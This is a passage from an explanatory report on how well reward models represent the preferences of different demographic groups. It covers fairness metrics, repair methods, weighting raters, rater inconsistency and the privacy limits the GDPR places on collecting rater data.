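The developer also has to decide what the model should do when members of the population disagree. Wu and Bodhwani distinguish three objectives. Overton pluralism means covering the range of views that people in the population support. Steerable pluralism means following a particular view or group's perspective when asked. Distributional pluralism means giving each answer as often as people in the population do. A chatbot that sets out the arguments for and against car-free streets might achieve Overton pluralism without showing how many people hold each view.

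A claim to represent people must therefore specify both an objective and a population. Of the 70 works that Wu and Bodhwani examined, only 29 specified both and based the population's views on evidence from real people. None of the 29 tested whether a model covers the range of views within a particular country or subgroup.

### A correct total with the groups reversed

A model can match a population as a whole without matching the groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two groups of equal size, where 80% of the first and 20% of the second choose an option. If a model predicts 20% for the first group and 80% for the second, its overall prediction of 50% is correct, but its predictions for the two groups are reversed.

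They measure the error with total variation distance, which is half the sum of the differences between the predicted and actual shares:

total variation distance = ½ Σ |predicted share − actual share|

The distance is 0 for the whole population but ½ × (0.6 + 0.6) = 0.6 for each group.

A conditioned reward model can predict the right total but the wrong share for each group, even when the groups differ in size. In the car-free pool of 70 opponents and 30 supporters, it might predict that 50% of opponents and 90% of supporters choose A. That gives the correct total of 62%, but the true shares are 80% of opponents and 20% of supporters. If the developer used this model to personalise answers, supporters would mostly get the case for keeping cars.

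A reward model with one score for everyone can't swap two groups' preferences on a single question, because it makes the same prediction for both. It can still be wrong about both, as when pooling predicts 62% for both opponents and supporters.

The overall distance can also be small when a model misses a view entirely. In another of Wu and Bodhwani's examples, people divide 70%, 20% and 10% among three answers, while a model predicts 70%, 30% and 0%. The distance is only 0.1, even though the model predicts no support for a view that one person in ten holds.

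### Which groups existing reward models match

Elle also measured how well seven reward models matched the opinions of 60 American demographic groups on 493 survey questions when the prompt described no group. The measure compares the answers a model predicts with those the group gave:

alignment = average over questions of (1 − distance / largest possible distance)

A score of 1 means a perfect match. When answers have a natural order, such as from "very good" to "very bad", the distance is larger if the predicted and actual answers are further apart. With only two answers, the distance is the difference between the predicted and actual shares. On the car-free question, a pooled reward model would therefore score 0.82 for opponents and 0.58 for supporters.

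The seven models best matched people from the American South with lower levels of formal education. People with family incomes below $30,000 also ranked well. Some religious groups and people with more extreme political views ranked worst. The order of the groups was similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 (1 would mean an identical order). The correlation was highest for income groups (0.91) and much lower for ethnic groups (0.3).

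The choice of model affected the scores more than the choice of group did. On PRISM, alignment with participants as a whole ranged from 0.732 to 0.930.

Some of the ranking could arise even if the models were not biased toward anyone's opinions. A reward model that gave every answer the same score would predict an even split on a yes-or-no question. Its alignment would be 0.95 with a group that divides 55 to 45, but 0.60 with one that divides 90 to 10. Groups with extreme views might therefore rank badly because their members agree with one another. Comparing the reward models with this equal-scoring model would show how much of the ranking this effect explains.

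Li, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, used PRISM participants' ratings of chatbot answers, which are closer to the data reward models learn from. For each pair of answers a participant had rated, they checked whether a reward model ranked the pair the same way. They then calculated each group's rate of agreement and the gap between the highest and lowest rates. The table summarises their results for six of the nine attributes they studied.

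| Attribute | Average gap across nine reward models (percentage points) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 2.5 | 0.8–5.6 |
| Age | 3.7 | 1.0–5.4 |
| Ethnicity | 5.8 | 3.5–8.4 |
| Location | 5.9 | 2.7–8.1 |
| English proficiency | 7.7 | 4.2–11.1 |
| Religion | 11.6 | 7.8–16.1 |

These gaps aren't directly comparable, because the largest gap tends to grow with the number of groups. If a reward model agreed with everyone 65% of the time and each group supplied 200 independent comparisons, the largest gap would still average about 6 points among three groups and 10 points among ten, by chance alone. Li and colleagues distinguish three genders but ten religious groups, some probably very small in PRISM. Chance is unlikely to explain all of the gaps, though, since differences by ethnicity were statistically significant for all nine models and differences by location for eight.

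A reward model's training data seem to affect the gaps. Two models built on the same language model but trained on different preferences had religion gaps of 14.9 and 9.9 points. Li and colleagues suspect that raters are unevenly distributed around the world. This is hard to check because, as *Rejected Dialects* (2025) notes, little is known about who rated most of the datasets used to train reward models.

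A reward model can also score the same answer differently depending on the demographic group in the prompt. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) reports that when only the demographic attribute in a prompt was changed, the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2 systematically gave identical answers higher scores if the attribute was white or male. Adding more raters from other groups might not fix this, because the fault lies in how the model responds to the prompt.

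### Making reward models agree equally with every group

Li and colleagues propose a repair called Fair Reward Modeling. They asked GPT-4o to answer controversial questions from the perspectives of different groups, then selected pairs of answers that a reward model scored very differently. Further training minimises

(1 − λ) × (difference between the two scores)² + λ × (change in the model's parameters)²

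The first term pushes the two scores together, and the second preserves what the model already knows. The developer sets the balance with λ.

| Reward model | Average gap between groups, before and after | Average score on four benchmark categories, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Based on Gemma, 2 billion parameters | 5.9 → 3.4 points | 65.4 → 60.8 |
| Based on Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 5.5 → 3.1 points | 90.9 → 82.3 |

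The repair nearly halved the gaps but made both models noticeably worse at judging chat, safety and reasoning. Li and colleagues report that agreement rose for some groups where it had been low and fell slightly for some where it had been high.

Developers should report how often the reward model agrees with each group, as well as the difference between groups, because a smaller difference isn't necessarily an improvement. A reward model that chose at random between two responses would agree with every group half the time, so the difference would be zero.

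Giving opposing perspectives equal scores is also not the same as representing them. Neither opponents nor supporters of car-free streets want A and B to score the same. If one of GPT-4o's answers contains a factual error, the training could raise that answer's score. Because GPT-4o wrote the perspectives, they may be stereotypes of what people in each group think.

### What matching raters to a population leaves out

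A developer can instead recruit or weight raters so that the pool matches the population, at some cost in precision. The smallest groups pose the greatest difficulty, because a few unusual people can determine the result. Wu and Bodhwani mention partial pooling as a remedy, which combines a group's own ratings with everyone else's. In a simple version,

estimated share = (n × group's share + k × overall share) / (n + k)

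Here n is the number of raters in the group, and k is the variance within groups divided by the variance between them, which is about 2 in the car-free example. If 20% of supporters chose A, the estimate is 23% with 30 supporters and 32% with five. Partial pooling therefore makes estimates more stable by moving those for small groups closer to the majority's.

Even an accurate estimate for a group doesn't describe every member, such as the fifth of supporters who prefer A. Wu and Bodhwani also recommend testing questions on which groups hardly differ, because a model that invents differences there is reproducing stereotypes.

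Volunteers may differ from the rest of their own group. The resulting error is

bias = (1 − share who volunteer) × (average among volunteers − average among the others)

Suppose 10% of a city's over-65s would sign up to rate chatbot answers online, and 40% of these volunteers prefer answer A, compared with 70% of other over-65s. The true share for the age group is 67%, but the estimate from the volunteers is 40%. Giving the volunteers more weight to match the census leaves this 27-point error unchanged and increases its effect on the total. Li and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with PRISM, which may overrepresent people who speak English and use the internet.

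A pool can also match the population's demographics but not its opinions. If the car-free pool had the same mix of ages, genders and ethnic groups as the city, demographic weighting would change nothing. Opponents and car park owners would still be overrepresented, and A would keep its 62% of the vote instead of falling to 49%.

Whom the reward model represents also depends on the answers offered, because raters can't choose a view they aren't shown. In the earlier three-answer version of the question, 17 of 100 raters preferred C, which closes the centre to cars only at weekends. If a developer asks the raters to compare only A and B, all 17 count as support for A. Recruiting a more diverse pool wouldn't reveal the missing option.

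### Estimating shares without group labels

The proportional method in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* groups people by their favourite answer instead of by demographics. It can't observe these groups directly, but it can limit their size. If 45% of raters prefer A to C, no more than 45% can rank A first, because anyone who ranks it first must also prefer it to C. The limit u for each answer is therefore the smallest share it receives against any other answer. The chatbot gives answer i with probability

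u<sub>i</sub> / Σ u<sub>j</sub>

In the earlier example, 45 raters rank the answers A, C, B, another 17 rank them C, A, B, and 38 rank them B, C, A.

| Answer | Raters who rank it first | Upper limit from the comparisons | Chatbot's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (keep cars) | 45% | 45% | 32.6% |
| B (go car-free) | 38% | 38% | 27.5% |
| C (weekends only) | 17% | 55% | 39.9% |

Groups A and B each receive 72% of their proportional share, while C receives more than twice its own. The method errs in this direction because it guarantees every group a minimum without knowing the groups' true sizes.

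The exact sizes can't be recovered, because different populations can produce identical comparisons. Suppose instead that 20 raters rank the answers A, B, C; 25 rank them A, C, B; 18 rank them B, C, A; 17 rank them C, A, B; and 20 rank them C, B, A. Every two-way result is the same as before, but 18 people rank B first instead of 38. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that methods that minimise an average penalty, such as reward model training, also can't reliably measure how much preferences vary without information about the raters.

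Proportional representation can also make the chosen answer less widely preferred. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* tested the method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. On average, the worst-represented film received 49% of its proportional share under the method and none under ordinary RLHF. But people preferred the method's choice to a random film only 60% of the time, compared with 78% for RLHF's choice. The paper proves that no method can guarantee every group some representation and also always choose an answer that beats every other by majority. In a test with a language model and ten colours, the worst-represented colour received only about 9% of its share.

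The method's results reflect the raters in proportion to their numbers. If the raters don't resemble the reference population, the developer still needs metadata or better recruitment to correct the mismatch.

### Unstable answers that look like diversity

Some of the disagreement that these methods preserve may not reflect anyone's preferences. Suppose 60 raters prefer A to B, and another 40 have no opinion and choose at random. The expected result is 80 votes for A and 20 for B. A developer might then try to protect a minority who prefer B, even though none of the raters do.

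Ghafouri and colleagues looked for such cases by comparing the scores each person gave to nearly identical material. One PRISM participant scored the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. A rater in PluriHarms gave harm scores of 100 and 0 to two versions of a dangerous request about a nuclear reactor. Scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of the comparable pairs in PRISM and 36% of those in PluriHarms.

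In 44 PRISM cases, a participant gave different scores to the same text. Ghafouri and colleagues attributed 25 of these to having no real opinion, 14 to opinions formed on the spot and 4 to confusion about the task. They considered only one a genuine but unsettled preference.

Removing inconsistent raters flipped 18.6% of the majority verdicts on harm, and it also changes whom the reward model represents. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of raters gave harm scores 13 points higher on average, so a reward model trained on the remaining ratings would reflect a stricter group of people.

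An audit of the raters' demographics would probably miss this change. Demographics, ideology and psychological traits explained little or none of the variation in consistency, so a filtered pool could keep the same mix of ages and political views while losing many of its more permissive members.

The rating scale may explain part of the link between consistency and strictness. Someone who gives every prompt 100 is perfectly consistent, while someone who uses the middle of the scale can vary in both directions. Filtering for consistency might therefore remove some people for making finer distinctions. A developer could reduce this risk by repeating some questions and giving less weight to the answers that change, instead of discarding all of a person's ratings.

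Consistency checks also miss raters who understand the question differently than the developer intended. A rater who always takes "helpful" to mean emotionally supportive will look reliable, even if the developer meant informative. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or weighting raters by consistency produces better reward models.

### Raters who withhold information

Matching raters to a population also depends on their willingness to describe themselves truthfully. For *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP*, Huang, Fleisig and Klein (2023) surveyed about 150 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Nearly 80% said they would answer untruthfully if a question felt like a violation of their privacy. 52% would do so if asked about their age, 41.5% about their gender and 32% about their education. Unlike the impostors who lie to qualify for a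 task, these workers may lie only to protect their privacy. Huang and colleagues recommend explaining why the information is necessary, since workers are more willing to trust people with a good reputation and a clear purpose.

Others refuse to answer, which can bias the result if refusal is related to opinion. Suppose 10 of the 30 supporters of car-free streets won't state their position, including all 6 who chose A. The other 20 all chose B. If the developer drops the 10 who refused and weights the two sides equally, A's share falls from 50% to 40%. With the earlier settings for the last step of RLHF, the chatbot recommends B about 98% of the time instead of half the time.

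The developer could keep the raters who refused to share their stance as a separate group. This would preserve their ratings, but no census shows how large the group should be. The developer could instead guess their stance from past ratings, but that would override their decision to keep it private.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also restricts what developers can record. Article 9 prohibits processing data that reveal ethnic origin, political opinions, religious beliefs, health or sexual orientation, among other things, unless an exception applies. It does not list age, gender or education. The most useful exception for developers is explicit consent, which raters must give freely and can withdraw. It is therefore risky to require details covered by Article 9 as a condition of paid work, but if the questions are optional, some raters will skip them.

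Inferring raters' views from their ratings doesn't necessarily avoid the restriction in Article 9 of the GDPR. In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice held that Article 9 also covers data that reveal protected facts indirectly. A value profile or estimated viewpoint that reveals a rater's politics could therefore need the same protection as a questionnaire answer.

The GDPR may soon change. The European Commission proposed a package of amendments in November 2025 (Rijo, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*, 2026), and member states agreed their negotiating position in October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). According to White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, this position keeps the existing definition of personal data and sets standards for pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes. It would also make it easier to use personal data for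 AI training. The privacy campaign group noyb says in *AI* (2026) that this change creates "massive loopholes for AI". Member states must still negotiate with the European Parliament, so their agreement doesn't itself change Article 9.

Looser rules wouldn't make raters more willing to disclose their politics or religion. Different rules in different places can also distort an international pool. A developer might have political views on record for most of its American raters but few of its European ones. If it then balanced the pool by politics and left out everyone whose views were missing, it would lose most of its European raters but might still describe the reward model as global.
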